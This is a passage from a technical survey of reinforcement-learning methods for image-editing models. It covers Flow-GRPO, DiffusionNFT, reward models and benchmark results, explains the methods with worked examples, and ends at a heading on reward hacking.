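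For example, one number in the latent might be x_t = 0.2 halfway through sampling, with v = −1.2. The estimated noise is then 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = −0.4. With a step of 0.05, the deterministic solver always moves to 0.26. With a = 0.7, the random sampler instead draws from a Gaussian with mean 0.270 and standard deviation 0.157. If it draws 0.40 and the finished edit turns out well, training can gradually make that draw more probable by adjusting the velocity. Changing the velocity from −1.2 to −1.4 would move the mean to 0.282, closer to 0.40, and make the draw about 1.065 times as probable.

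In a text-rendering test, Liu and colleagues found that a noise level of a = 0.1 slowed learning because the samples hardly varied, and that a = 0.7 worked well. Much larger values ruined the images, so the reward fell to zero and training failed.

### Comparing edits within a group

Flow-GRPO takes its name from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that developers first used on language models. It gives each edit an advantage, which is the edit's reward compared with the rest of its group:

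A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four attempts at "make the car red" receive rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.212, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training makes the steps that produced the last edit more probable and those that produced the first less probable, while the two middle edits have no direct effect. Subtracting the group's mean also corrects for the difficulty of the request, so an editor isn't rewarded just for receiving easy instructions.

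For each step of each edit, let ρ be the new probability of the step divided by its old probability. Training maximizes the average of

min( ρ · A_i , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i ) − λ · KL

The clip function limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops increasing once the probability of a good step has risen by 20% or that of a bad step has fallen by 20%. But if an update makes a good step less probable, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the penalty keeps growing as the step's probability falls.

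KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the editor's distribution has moved from that of the original editor. Since both distributions are Gaussians with the same variance, it has a simple form at each step:

KL = (Δ / 2) · ( σ_t (1 − t) / 2t + 1 / σ_t )² · ‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

This is the squared difference between the new and original velocities, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the step.

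Liu and colleagues measured how much the penalty helps in text-to-image generation. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward for getting objects, counts and positions right. The model reached 0.95 on GenEval with or without the penalty, but an image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. With a reward learned from human preferences, dropping the penalty did not hurt quality, but images from different starting noise became nearly identical. The penalty makes training take longer, and they still saw occasional reward hacking with it.

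Luo and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to train the editor OmniGen2 with their reward model, EditScore. Each update used 12 edits for each of 24 requests, or 288 edits in total. They sampled each edit in 20 steps, or 5,760 steps per update, with a noise level of 0.9 and a KL weight λ of 0.04. EditScore gives each edit two ratings, which takes 576 judge calls per update.

Sampling takes a lot of computation, so developers use fewer steps in training than in normal use. Liu and colleagues trained with 10 steps and tested with 40, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. Cutting to 5 steps brought no consistent further gain. Reusing old samples can also reduce computation. GRPO normally discards samples after a few updates because they come from an outdated model. *OP-GRPO* (2026) keeps them and corrects for the mismatch with importance sampling, which reweights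 them by probability ratios.

### Which steps deserve the credit

Flow-GRPO gives every denoising step of an edit the same advantage, as *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out. If the editor paints the wrong car red in the third of twenty steps and does the other nineteen well, Flow-GRPO penalizes all twenty equally.

He, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TempFlow-GRPO*, measured how much each sampling step affects the reward. They ran the deterministic sampler but added randomness at only one step, so any difference in the final reward had to come from that step. Over 200 text-to-image prompts with 24 images each, rewards varied most when the random step was one of the first three and hardly varied when it was near the end, by which point the picture's content is settled.

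Plain Flow-GRPO does the reverse and gives late steps the largest updates. The size of a step's contribution to the gradient is proportional to √(Δ(1 − t)/t), which grows as t approaches 0, the clean end. A late step adds little noise, so a tiny change in the predicted mean changes the step's probability a lot. He and colleagues correct this by multiplying each step's objective by the amount of noise the sampler adds there, σ_t√Δ. For steps of equal size, relative to the middle of the process, this gives:

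| Time t | Noise added | Size of the update, plain | Size of the update, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (early, noisy) | 3.00 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 (late, nearly clean) | 0.33 | 3.00 | 1 |

The correction makes the step at t = 0.1 count as much as the one at t = 0.9, instead of nine times as much.

TempFlow-GRPO also uses the one-random-step procedure to assign rewards, which He and colleagues call trajectory branching. The sampler runs deterministically to a chosen step, tries several random versions of that step, and finishes each one deterministically. The rewards of the finished images measure the value of the random choice at that step, so there is no need to train a reward model that can rate half-noisy images. He and colleagues compare branches that share the same starting noise, because differences in starting noise would otherwise obscure the effect of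 the random step. Each group of 24 has four starting noises with six branches each. Branching requires extra sampling because each step under study needs its own finished images, but He and colleagues report faster progress than Flow-GRPO even per GPU hour.

These results all come from text-to-image generation. In editing, the source image already fixes most of the layout, so the early steps may determine less. Still, Luo and colleagues improved OmniGen2 more with TempFlow-GRPO than with Flow-GRPO, which suggests that at least part of the benefit carries over to editing.

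### DiffusionNFT

To compute step probabilities, methods in the Flow-GRPO family need a random sampler that takes simple steps, and they have to store every partly noisy image along the way. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) raises a more theoretical objection. Flow matching trains the network on mixtures of a finished picture and noise, whereas Flow-GRPO trains it only on images from its own sampling runs, so the network is no longer guaranteed to describe a valid path between noise and pictures.

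DiffusionNFT (negative-aware fine-tuning) goes back to the ordinary flow-matching loss and uses no probabilities. It first converts each reward R into a weight r between 0 and 1:

r = ½ + ½ · clip( (R − mean of the group) / Z , −1, 1 )

Z is a normalizing factor, such as the standard deviation of rewards over all requests. With Z = 0.4, the rewards 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 become weights of 0.125, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.875.

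A weighted loss that only pulls the network toward good samples would ignore the information in the bad ones. DiffusionNFT therefore defines two mixtures of the velocity being trained, v_θ, and the velocity of the model that made the samples, v_old:

v⁺ = (1 − β) v_old + β v_θ

v⁻ = (1 + β) v_old − β v_θ

If v_θ moves away from v_old in some direction, v⁺ moves the same way and v⁻ moves the opposite way. The loss is

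L = r · ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v⁻ − v‖²

where v is the usual flow-matching target for the sampled edit. A good edit has a large r, so the first term dominates and v_θ moves toward the velocity that produces that edit. For a bad edit the second term dominates. Bringing v⁻ closer to the target then means moving v_θ away from it.

The algebra reduces to something simple. For a single sample, the loss is lowest at

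v_θ = v_old + ((2r − 1) / β) · (v − v_old)

Suppose that, for one number in the latent, v_old is −1.0, the target is −1.2 and β = 1. The best edit, with r = 0.875, pulls the velocity to −1.15, three-quarters of the way to the target. The worst edit, with r = 0.125, would push it to −0.85 if its target were the same. An average edit, with r = 0.5, pulls the velocity back to −1.0, its old value. In practice the network averages over many samples, so it moves in the direction that separates good edits from bad ones.

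Training mixes the finished edit x_0 with fresh noise at a random t and computes the loss on that mixture, so it doesn't use the intermediate sampling steps that produced the edit. The developer can therefore sample with any solver, including fast deterministic ones, and needs to store only the finished edits and their rewards. The edits in a group differ because they start from different noise.

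The UniWorld team's Edit-R1 uses this freedom. *UniWorld-V2* reports sampling each edit in only 6 steps with the fast solver DPM-Solver, at 512 × 512 pixels. Like Luo and colleagues' Flow-GRPO setup, it uses 12 edits per group and 24 groups per update, but each update needs 1,728 sampling steps instead of 5,760.

In text-to-image tests on single rewards, Zheng and colleagues found DiffusionNFT 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. It raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 updates, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score is low because they switch off classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. With guidance on, the model scores 0.63 before reward training. Leaving guidance out avoids optimizing two predictions at once, and the reward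 training more than makes up for the lower starting score.

In their ablations, rewards collapsed almost at once when they removed the v⁻ term. Replacing the sampling model with the trained model after every round gave quick early progress and then a collapse, so they updated the sampling model as a running average of the trained one. Weighting the loss toward the clean end also caused a collapse, while weighting it toward the noisy end made training more stable. This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that the early, noisy steps matter most. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) has since extended the method to generators that predict an average velocity over a time interval instead of an instantaneous one.

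The UniWorld team compared DiffusionNFT with Flow-GRPO for training the editor FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], and DiffusionNFT did better on ImgEdit. The comparison did not include TempFlow-GRPO. Luo and colleagues' results show that Flow-GRPO can also improve an editor considerably.

### When the edits in a group look alike

These methods came from text-to-image generation, where one prompt can produce very different pictures. An editor has far less freedom. Twelve attempts at "make the car red" share the same street, sky and car, and a good editor gets nearly all of them right. More randomness in the sampler would make the edits more varied but would also damage detail the editor should keep. The UniWorld team gives this trade-off between variety and quality as one reason to avoid random samplers in editing.

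Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes similar edits look very different. Compare the earlier group with one in which all four edits are excellent:

| | Worst edit | Middle two | Best edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, mixed group | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Rewards, excellent group | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Advantage, either group | −1.41 | 0 | +1.41 |
| Weight r, mixed group (Z = 0.4) | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
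| Weight r, excellent group (Z = 0.4) | 0.488 | 0.5 | 0.512 |

A reward gap of 0.02 produces the same advantages as a gap of 0.6. Few judges can reliably distinguish a 0.96 edit from a 0.98 edit, so when every edit in a group is excellent, the editor mostly learns the judge's random errors, as strongly as it would learn a real difference.

The UniWorld team removes such groups from training. Edit-R1 discards a group if its mean reward is above 0.9 and its spread is below 0.05. The Edit-R1 paper calls the spread a variance in one place and a standard deviation in another. It is probably a standard deviation, since almost any group with a mean above 0.9 has a variance below 0.05.

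The filter helped only slightly. Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 scored 7.54 on GEdit-Bench before reward training, 7.74 after training without the filter (7.72 in the paper's text), and 7.76 with it. The last two rows of the table suggest why the filter may have helped so little. If Z is the standard deviation over all requests, which the paper gives as an example, DiffusionNFT already assigns the excellent group weights close to 0.5, leaving little noise to filter out. Noise is a more serious problem for methods that divide by each group's own spread, as Flow-GRPO does in its basic form.

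The filter also keeps groups in which every edit fails in the same way. Rewards of 0.10, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.12 again give the same advantages, and the judge's errors are probably no smaller. Keeping these groups may still make sense, because an editor that fails at a task needs whatever signal the rewards contain more than one that already succeeds.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) address the same problem in *CogniEdit*. They observe that edits of one input vary little even with random sampling, which makes advantages computed within a group unstable. They therefore subtract the mean reward of the whole batch of requests and divide by the batch's standard deviation, so that small differences within a group stay small.

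The drawback is that the advantage again depends on how difficult the request is. Suppose four restyling edits earn 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96, and four removal edits earn 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The batch mean is 0.665, so the best removal has a negative advantage, and training makes it less likely even though the editor should learn from it. The formula in the paper also averages the normalized rewards of each group into one value, which would give all four restyling edits +0.92 and all four removals −0.92. An edit could then affect its own advantage only by shifting its group's average, which would leave little information about which edit was better. The code may not do this, but the pseudocode in the supplement has the same formula.

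### Dense gradients in CogniEdit

CogniEdit also changes how the training signal reaches the sampling steps. Li and colleagues take five consecutive steps from a random starting point and add up the log-ratios of the new and old step probabilities. They clip the sum and use it as one ratio for all five steps. At the start of an update, when the new and old weights are the same, this method moves the weights in the same direction as treating the steps separately. Any benefit must therefore come from clipping the sum or from letting gradients pass between the steps.

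Passing gradients between sampling steps normally means running them backward through the network once per step, which can make them grow or shrink out of control. Li and colleagues block the gradient where the partly noisy image enters the network, but not where the sampler adds the network's output to that image. Gradients from later steps then reach earlier ones only through that addition.

They trained Qwen-Image-Edit for 500 updates on about 4,000 requests. Their judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rated each edit for match to the instruction, coherence and consistency with the source. CogniEdit has a second component, which redirects the network's attention to specific words such as "purple" or "five". On the part of the test set KRIS-Bench that requires reasoning, Li and colleagues tried each component alone:

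| Version | Preservation | Instruction following | Average of four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 71.33 | 35.03 | 55.48 |
| Dense gradients only | 62.67 | 41.73 | 54.66 |
| Attention component only | 41.67 | 35.04 | 46.11 |
| Both | 71.50 | 40.14 | 59.29 |

Dense gradients alone improved instruction following by almost 7 points but lowered preservation by almost 9, so the average fell slightly. Only the combination beat the starting editor. On GEdit-Bench, graded by Qwen2.5-VL-72B, CogniEdit scored 7.29 against 7.40 for the original Qwen-Image-Edit, so the gain on difficult instructions did not extend to ordinary requests. Li and colleagues compare dense and standard GRPO only by CLIP score during training, which rose faster and more steadily with the dense version. CLIP score measures agreement with the text, so it would not reflect a loss of preservation.

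### Training on fixed preference pairs

Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT both generate new edits throughout training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method behind EditHF's editor training, works from a fixed set of chosen and rejected edits instead. Let E_θ(x) be the editor's flow-matching error on picture x and E_ref(x) the error of the original editor at the same noise and time. The version of DPO for diffusion models compares how the two errors have changed:

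D = [ E_θ(chosen) − E_ref(chosen) ] − [ E_θ(rejected) − E_ref(rejected) ]

L = −log sigmoid(−k · D)

The constant k sets how strongly D affects the loss. At the start, D is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the error on the chosen edit falls from 0.30 to 0.28 and the error on the rejected one rises from 0.30 to 0.33, then D is −0.05, and with k = 20 the loss drops to 0.31. Most of that drop comes from the larger error on the rejected edit. Because the loss depends only on D, an editor can lower it without getting better at the chosen edit.

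DPO needs no judge and no sampling during training, so it takes little enough compute to use on large data sets. The Qwen team used it for the large round of preference training on Qwen-Image and kept GRPO, which is slower, for the small final round. DPO's weakness is that the pairs stay the same while the editor changes. After some training, the editor no longer makes the mistakes in the rejected pictures, and nobody has rated its new mistakes. Zheng and colleagues note that DPO, like reward weighting, also approximates the picture's true log-probability with a bound. Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, reward weighting and a flow-matching version of DPO, including variants that collect new samples during training. Flow-GRPO outperformed them all by a large margin, though the comparison was on text-to-image generation.

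### Gradients straight from the judge

A single score contains very little information about an image with a million pixels. If the reward model is a differentiable neural network, the developer can compute how the score would change with each pixel and backpropagate that gradient through the image decoder and the last sampling steps into the editor's weights. Each edit then gives a detailed direction for improvement, and training needs no step probabilities or random sampler. The best-known method of this kind is ReFL (reward feedback learning), from 2023.

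The reward must be differentiable, which rules out some of the best judges. EditScore generates its reasoning and then a number as text, and choosing discrete tokens is not differentiable. An average over token probabilities, like the UniWorld team's score, is differentiable in principle, as are EditReward's predicted means and OneReward's probability of "yes". But the gradient still has to pass through a vision-language model with billions of parameters, which takes a lot of memory.

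The other limit is that reward gradients reach only some of the sampling steps. Zheng and colleagues describe these gradients as highly effective, but note that memory use and exploding gradients confine them to the low-noise steps at the end of sampling. He and colleagues found that those steps have almost no effect on the reward's variation. A gradient that reaches only them can adjust texture, color and sharpness, but it can hardly make the editor remove the right man. Pixel-level gradients also efficiently find patterns that raise the judge's score without making the image look better to a person.

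### Editors that generate tokens

Some editors represent the picture as a sequence of discrete tokens and predict them as a language model predicts words. These autoregressive editors avoid the original difficulty. The model computes an exact probability for each token, and the product is the probability of the whole picture. Sampling is random, so a group of edits varies without any change to the sampler, and GRPO works as it does for text. *The Promise of RL for Autoregressive Image Editing* (Ahmadi et al., 2025) trained an editor called EARL this way. It compared supervised training, reasoning before the edit, and reinforcement learning with a large vision-language model as the judge, and found that reinforcement learning helped most. UniGen-1.5, another discrete-token model from 2025, uses shared reward models to train text-to-image generation and editing together.

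## How much editors improve

A developer can use a reward model to choose training data, to choose among several finished edits, or to train an editor on its own attempts. On GEdit-Bench's ten-point scale, the gains range from almost nothing to 0.93 points. Most of the large gains are for editors that started out weak. Some of the small gains are no bigger than the difference between two labs' scores for the same untrained editor.

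### Filtering the training data

Wu and colleagues used EditReward to clean up ShareGPT-4o-Image, a public set of about 46,000 editing examples made with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Scoring the whole set took under three GPU hours. They then fine-tuned Step1X-Edit on the highest-scoring 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 examples and, for comparison, on all of them. GPT-4o graded the results on GEdit-Bench:

| Training data for Step1X-Edit | English instructions | Chinese instructions |
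|---|---|---|
| None (original editor) | 6.44 | 6.98 |
| All 46,000 examples | 6.78 | 6.58 |
| Best 30,000 | 6.96 | 6.89 |
| Best 20,000 | 7.09 | 7.00 |
| Best 10,000 | 6.94 | 6.99 |

In English, the best subset raised the score by 0.64. About half of the gain came from the data set and half from the filter. All of it was in semantic consistency, which rose from 7.13 to 7.85, while perceptual quality fell from 7.00 to 6.93.

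In Chinese, training on the unfiltered data lowered the editor's score by 0.40, and training on the filtered data raised it by only 0.02. The baseline score looks odd, though. Wu and colleagues also report scores on the requests that every model in the comparison could process. Every other editor scores lower on the full Chinese set than on this subset, or within 0.03 of it, but the original Step1X-Edit scores 0.20 higher on the full set. If its two scores are in the wrong columns, the gain from the filtered data on the full set is 0.22.

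Wu and colleagues found the best subset size by comparing GEdit-Bench scores, so the 7.09 is slightly inflated. The choice of size doesn't affect the main result, since all three subsets beat the full set in both languages.

### Choosing the best of several edits

An editor makes a different edit from each starting noise, so a developer can generate N edits for one request, score them and return the highest-scoring one. This method, called best-of-N selection, doesn't change the editor.

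Luo and colleagues tested selection on GEdit-Bench, using EditScore to choose among the outputs of each of three editors. OmniGen2 improved most and Qwen-Image-Edit least, with FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] in between. Selecting by the average of four scoring passes gave better edits than selecting by a single pass.

A rough formula accounts for both findings. Suppose the quality of an editor's attempts at one request follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the judge's scores have correlation ρ with true quality. The expected gain is then

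gain ≈ ρ · s · m_N

where m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.03 for N = 4 and 1.77 for N = 16. With s = 1 and ρ = 0.5, picking the best of four adds about half a point. An editor whose attempts vary less, with s = 0.3, gains only 0.15 from the same judge. A better judge raises ρ, which is what the extra scoring passes do. Generating 16 edits instead of four costs four times as much and raises the gain by only about 70%.

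Luo and colleagues attribute Qwen-Image-Edit's small gain to its earlier preference training. This fits the formula, because such training makes an editor's usual output more like its best output, which reduces s.

Best-of-N selection also takes little compute to forecast how much reinforcement learning can improve an editor, because both need an editor that sometimes does better than usual and a judge that can identify those better edits. Luo and colleagues picked OmniGen2 for their main training experiments because it gained most from selection. The drawback of selection is that it requires generating N edits for every request, while training is done once.

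### Training OmniGen2 with different judges

Luo and colleagues then trained OmniGen2 on its own edits with Flow-GRPO, keeping the editor fixed and changing only the judge that supplied the reward:

| Source of the reward | Semantic consistency | Perceptual quality | GEdit-Bench overall | ImgEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 6.72 | 7.20 | 6.28 | 3.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.87 | 6.86 | 6.22 | – |
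| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 6.89 | 7.21 | 6.42 | 3.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.24 | 7.41 | 6.73 | 3.66 |
| EditScore-7B, four passes | 7.20 | 7.46 | 6.68 | 3.63 |
| EditScore on Qwen3-VL-8B, four passes | 7.27 | 7.77 | 6.89 | 3.62 |

EditScore-7B did almost as well as GPT-4.1, whose scores it was trained to copy, and it is practical to run. Eight H100 GPUs computed the 576 scores for one update in about 18 seconds, roughly a fifth of the update's total time.

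Luo and colleagues conclude that untrained open models fail to give useful guidance. The GEdit-Bench results support this, with EditScore leading the 72B model by about 0.28 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.45). That interval accounts for the choice of test requests but not for variation between training runs. The claim is much weaker on ImgEdit, where the 72B model produced a gain of 0.20 points, compared with 0.23 for EditScore.

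Changing the learning rule also made a large difference. With the same EditScore-7B reward, TempFlow-GRPO, which corrects how much each sampling step counts, raised the same editor's score by 0.93 to 7.21, compared with a gain of 0.40 from plain Flow-GRPO.

Ordinary training settings also affected scores. Luo and colleagues kept the batch at 288 edits and tried groups of 8, 12 and 16 edits per request, scoring 7.07, 7.21 and 6.90 respectively. They argue that small groups make the advantages noisy and large groups leave too few different requests in each batch. Going from 12 to 16 lowered the score by 0.31 points, as much as replacing GPT-4.1 with the untrained 72B model. With only one score per setting, some of that difference may be due to chance.

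### Results on FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit

Luo and colleagues also trained FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], and three other teams each trained that editor, a version of Qwen-Image-Edit, or both. The last column of the table shows each gain as a fraction of the gap between the starting score and a perfect 10.

| Reward training | Editor | Before | After | Gain | Share of the remaining points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
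| EditScore | FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | 6.15 | 6.87 | 0.72 | 19% |
| UniWorld Edit-R1 | FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | 6.00 | 6.74 | 0.74 | 19% |
| ByteDance Edit-R1 | FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | 5.77 | 6.24 | 0.47 | 11% |
| FIRM | Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 | 7.54 | 7.84 | 0.30 | 12% |
| UniWorld Edit-R1 | Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 | 7.54 | 7.76 | 0.22 | 9% |
| ByteDance Edit-R1 | Qwen-Image-Edit | 7.45 | 7.50 | 0.05 | 2% |

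In *UniWorld-V2*, training also raised Kontext [dev] from 3.71 to 4.02 on ImgEdit. After training, the open model scored slightly higher than Black Forest Labs' closed Pro version on both tests. Object removal improved most, from 3.09 to 3.91, as one would expect if supervised training had left the editor prone to copying the source image.

UniWorld also compared judges of different sizes on Qwen-Image-Edit-2509. The editor reached 7.66 with a 7B judge and 7.74 with a 32B judge.

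Zhao and colleagues trained the same editor with their FIRM judge for 150 updates. Each update used 16 requests with 16 edits each, for a total of 2,400 requests, compared with 27,572 in the UniWorld team's data set. Their GEdit-Bench result was the best of the three on a Qwen editor, but their ImgEdit score of 4.42 was below UniWorld's 4.48.

FIRM's gain is in an unexpected place. Semantic consistency rose by only 0.10, while perceptual quality rose by 0.34, although the FIRM judge gives no score for image quality. Two runs with untrained Qwen3-VL judges raised quality by about the same amount, and their semantic consistency fell:

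| Reward for Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 | Semantic consistency | Perceptual quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.04 | 8.22 | 7.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.94 | 8.16 | 7.65 |
| FIRM-Edit-8B | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 |

Zhao and colleagues probably copied the first row from the UniWorld team's paper, since its scores match to two decimals, as do those of the other editors that both papers list. If Zhao and colleagues grade quality slightly more generously than the UniWorld team, that explains part of the 0.30. The comparison between judges doesn't depend on the first row, and in that comparison FIRM leads the untrained models by 0.15 and 0.19.

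Guo and colleagues, who built ByteDance's Edit-R1, trained Kontext with several versions of their verifier. Their results make it possible to compare a judge's accuracy on human-ranked pairs with the editor it produces:

| Judge | Accuracy on the team's pairs | Trained editor on GEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained editor | – | 5.77 |
| 3B verifier, before human preferences | 69.3% | 5.63 |
| 3B verifier, after human preferences | 72.0% | 6.10 |
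| 7B verifier, before human preferences | 75.4% | 6.20 |
| Seed-1.5-VL | 79.3% | 6.03 |
| 7B verifier, after human preferences | 82.2% | 6.24 |

Pairwise accuracy is a poor predictor of how useful a judge is in training. Raising the 3B verifier's accuracy by less than three points improved the editor by 0.47, while raising the 7B verifier's by nearly seven points improved it by 0.04. Seed-1.5-VL was more accurate than three of the other judges but produced a worse editor than two of them, mainly because perceptual quality dropped from 7.25 to 6.44. Accuracy may still work as a minimum requirement, since the least accurate judge left the editor worse than before.

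### Why strong editors gain less

The score ceiling doesn't fully explain the difference in gains. An editor at 7.5 has less room to improve than one at 6, but if that were the only reason, each method would recover a similar share of the remaining points on both editors. UniWorld's Edit-R1 recovered 19% on Kontext and 9% on Qwen, and ByteDance's recovered 11% and 2%.

A second reason is that Qwen-Image-Edit had already been through preference training. Guo and colleagues explain their 0.05 result similarly, saying that the editor already benefits from best-of-N scaling.

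The third reason is that a strong editor's attempts at the same request are nearly all alike, so the judge has few differences to rank them by. The best-of-N formula applies here too, with a small s and probably a smaller ρ.

A strong editor's remaining gains are in its weak spots. On ImgEdit, Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 rose from 3.39 to 3.90 on requests that combine several edits and from 4.04 to 4.37 on extracting objects, while its scores for replacing objects and changing backgrounds fell very slightly. In the ByteDance experiment, Qwen-Image-Edit's semantic consistency on motion changes rose from 4.01 to 4.62 and its score in another category fell from 9.00 to 8.69, but the average gain of 0.05 hides both changes. These results support HP-Edit's approach of training only on requests that the editor does not already handle perfectly.

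### Edits that need reasoning

Strong editors have much more to gain on requests that the user doesn't spell out, such as showing a scene at a later time. *ThinkRL-Edit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Flow-GRPO tries out different ways of drawing an edit but not different ideas of what to draw. Its method explores both.

The editor's language component first writes a plan that breaks the instruction into simple changes. The image generator makes a group of edits from the plan. The language component then writes corrections for each edit, and the generator makes a second edit from the corrected plan. All first and second attempts go into the group.

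For the reward, Gemini writes a list of yes-or-no questions about each request, and the reasoning score is the share that Qwen3-VL answers with "yes". Two other scores cover preservation and image quality. Li and colleagues don't add the three scores together, because an unchanged picture gets a very high preservation score. They train only on edits that rank in the same order on all three scores.

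Suppose edit A gets 0.9 for reasoning, 0.8 for preservation and 0.9 for quality, and edit B gets 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. A scores higher on all three, so it ranks above B. Edit C, a nearly unchanged copy of the input image, gets 0.1, 1.0 and 0.95. It beats A and B on preservation and quality but loses on reasoning, so it has no consistent place in the order and training skips it. The advantages of the remaining edits are computed from the average of each edit's three scores.

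Training then updates the language component through the probabilities of the words it wrote, and the generator through the probabilities of its sampling steps. On KRIS-Bench, a test of edits that require knowledge, the Qwen editor's overall score rose from 62.77 to 71.65. BAGEL, a weaker editor, rose from 48.69 to 70.97. Li and colleagues also added the parts of the method to the Qwen editor one at a time:

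| Version of the Qwen editor | Instruction following | Preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.54 | 76.37 |
| With planning and corrections, no training | 59.68 | 75.60 |
| Training the image generator | 60.79 | 74.67 |
| Training the language component as well | 66.82 | 78.58 |
| Adding planning during training | 69.29 | 77.81 |
| Adding corrections during training | 71.16 | 77.52 |

Training the image generator, which is all that Flow-GRPO does, added 1.1 points, while the steps that involve the language component added more than 10. For these requests, the main difficulty was evidently determining what the picture should show. However, planning and correcting nearly double the time per edit.

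The choice of reward also affected the results. Instruction following scored 64.28 with an ordinary rating from 1 to 5. The questions raised the score to 68.04, and the ordering rule raised it to 71.16, while preservation fell from 78.81 to 77.52.

The largest improvement was on RISE-Bench, another reasoning test, where the Qwen editor's overall score rose from 8.9% to 29.7%. However, Li and colleagues seem to have tested the trained editors on far fewer questions than the original. The original editor's scores are consistent with 32 correct out of 360, while the trained editors' category scores are all multiples of one-sixteenth, and 29.7% is 19 out of 64. If they picked those 64 questions at random, the improvement is too large to be chance, but its size is uncertain by several points.

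### Whether the grader favors the training

GPT-4.1 supplied EditScore's training labels and is also the usual grader for GEdit-Bench and ImgEdit. EditScore uses a modified version of GEdit-Bench's prompt and combines its two scores in the same way. An editor trained with EditScore is therefore optimized for much the same judgments it is later graded on. If GPT-4.1 gives less weight to preservation than people do, as Step1X-Edit's user study suggested, the reward and the benchmarks share that error, and benchmark scores could rise without people liking the pictures any better.

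The objection applies most directly to EditScore. UniWorld's Edit-R1 uses Qwen2.5-VL-32B as its reward model without further training. EditReward learned from human ratings, and ByteDance's verifier learned from other models and then from human preferences. On Kontext, EditScore's gain of 0.72 is no larger than UniWorld's 0.74, which is hard to explain if the shared grader was responsible for much of EditScore's gain. However, all these judges are vision-language models and may miss the same things.

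In one of two checks, Luo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 grade two trained editors, and both rated the same editor higher. GPT-5 did not grade the untrained editor, so this check doesn't confirm that training helped.

The other check, on the Emu Edit test set, uses CLIP and DINO instead of a vision-language model. The scores that improve measure similarity to the source image, and they also rise when an editor makes smaller changes.

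Human comparisons are better evidence. In UniWorld's user study, participants picked the best edit from the trained Kontext, the original Kontext [dev] and the closed Kontext Pro. They preferred the trained editor to the original on both instruction following and image quality. They also preferred it to Pro overall because it followed instructions better, although Pro's images looked slightly better.

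Guo and colleagues report a good-same-bad score of +23.2 for their trained Kontext against the original. This score is usually the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost. If there were no ties, the trained editor won about 62% of the time.

For ThinkRL-Edit, 34 people each judged 24 sets of edits by five editors. They chose the trained Qwen editor as best at following the instruction 48% of the time and the original 10%. The gaps were narrower for preservation, at 31% against 23%, and for image quality, at 24% against 19%. These studies confirm that people can see the improvement, but they don't show how many benchmark points it corresponds to.

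### Different baselines for the same editor

The three teams that trained Kontext [dev] scored it at 5.77, 6.00 and 6.15 on the same benchmark before training. These scores differ by up to 0.38, more than any of the gains on Qwen editors in the table above. OmniGen2 starts at 6.28 in one paper and 6.41 in another. For Step1X-Edit, Guo and colleagues report 5.90, Wu and colleagues 6.44 and the UniWorld team 6.97, though the last figure may be for a later version.

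The same editor's starting score may differ between papers because of factors such as the number of sampling steps, the image size, the starting noise and changes to the grader. These factors matter little when one team grades an editor the same way before and after training, but they do matter for rankings across papers. For example, the Kontext trained with EditScore reaches 6.87 and UniWorld's reaches 6.74, but the EditScore version started higher and gained slightly less.

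### Whether a wide spread of scores helps

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both graded two editors that differ only in their reward. One was trained with an EditScore that learned from GPT-4.1's labels, and the other with an EditScore that learned from GPT-5's. The first editor scored higher with both graders, 6.38 to 6.29 with GPT-4.1 and 5.83 to 5.77 with GPT-5. Luo and colleagues use this result to argue that the spread of a reward can matter more than the accuracy of its labels.

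The difference is too small to support that. In their other comparison of two trained editors on GEdit-Bench, the margin of error was about ±0.17, twice the gap here. The second grader adds little evidence because it scored edits from the same two training runs. Neither run improved much on the untrained OmniGen2, which scores 6.28. One editor gained about 0.1 and the other almost nothing.

The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. Flow-GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, so multiplying every score by the same factor leaves the advantages unchanged. A wider spread can help only if it separates edits within a group more clearly, for instance by breaking ties between whole-number scores, or if real differences grow proportionally more than the judge's random errors. Testing this would require measuring the spread within groups of OmniGen2's own edits and doing several training runs for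 each set of labels.

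## Reward hacking and the unchanged image

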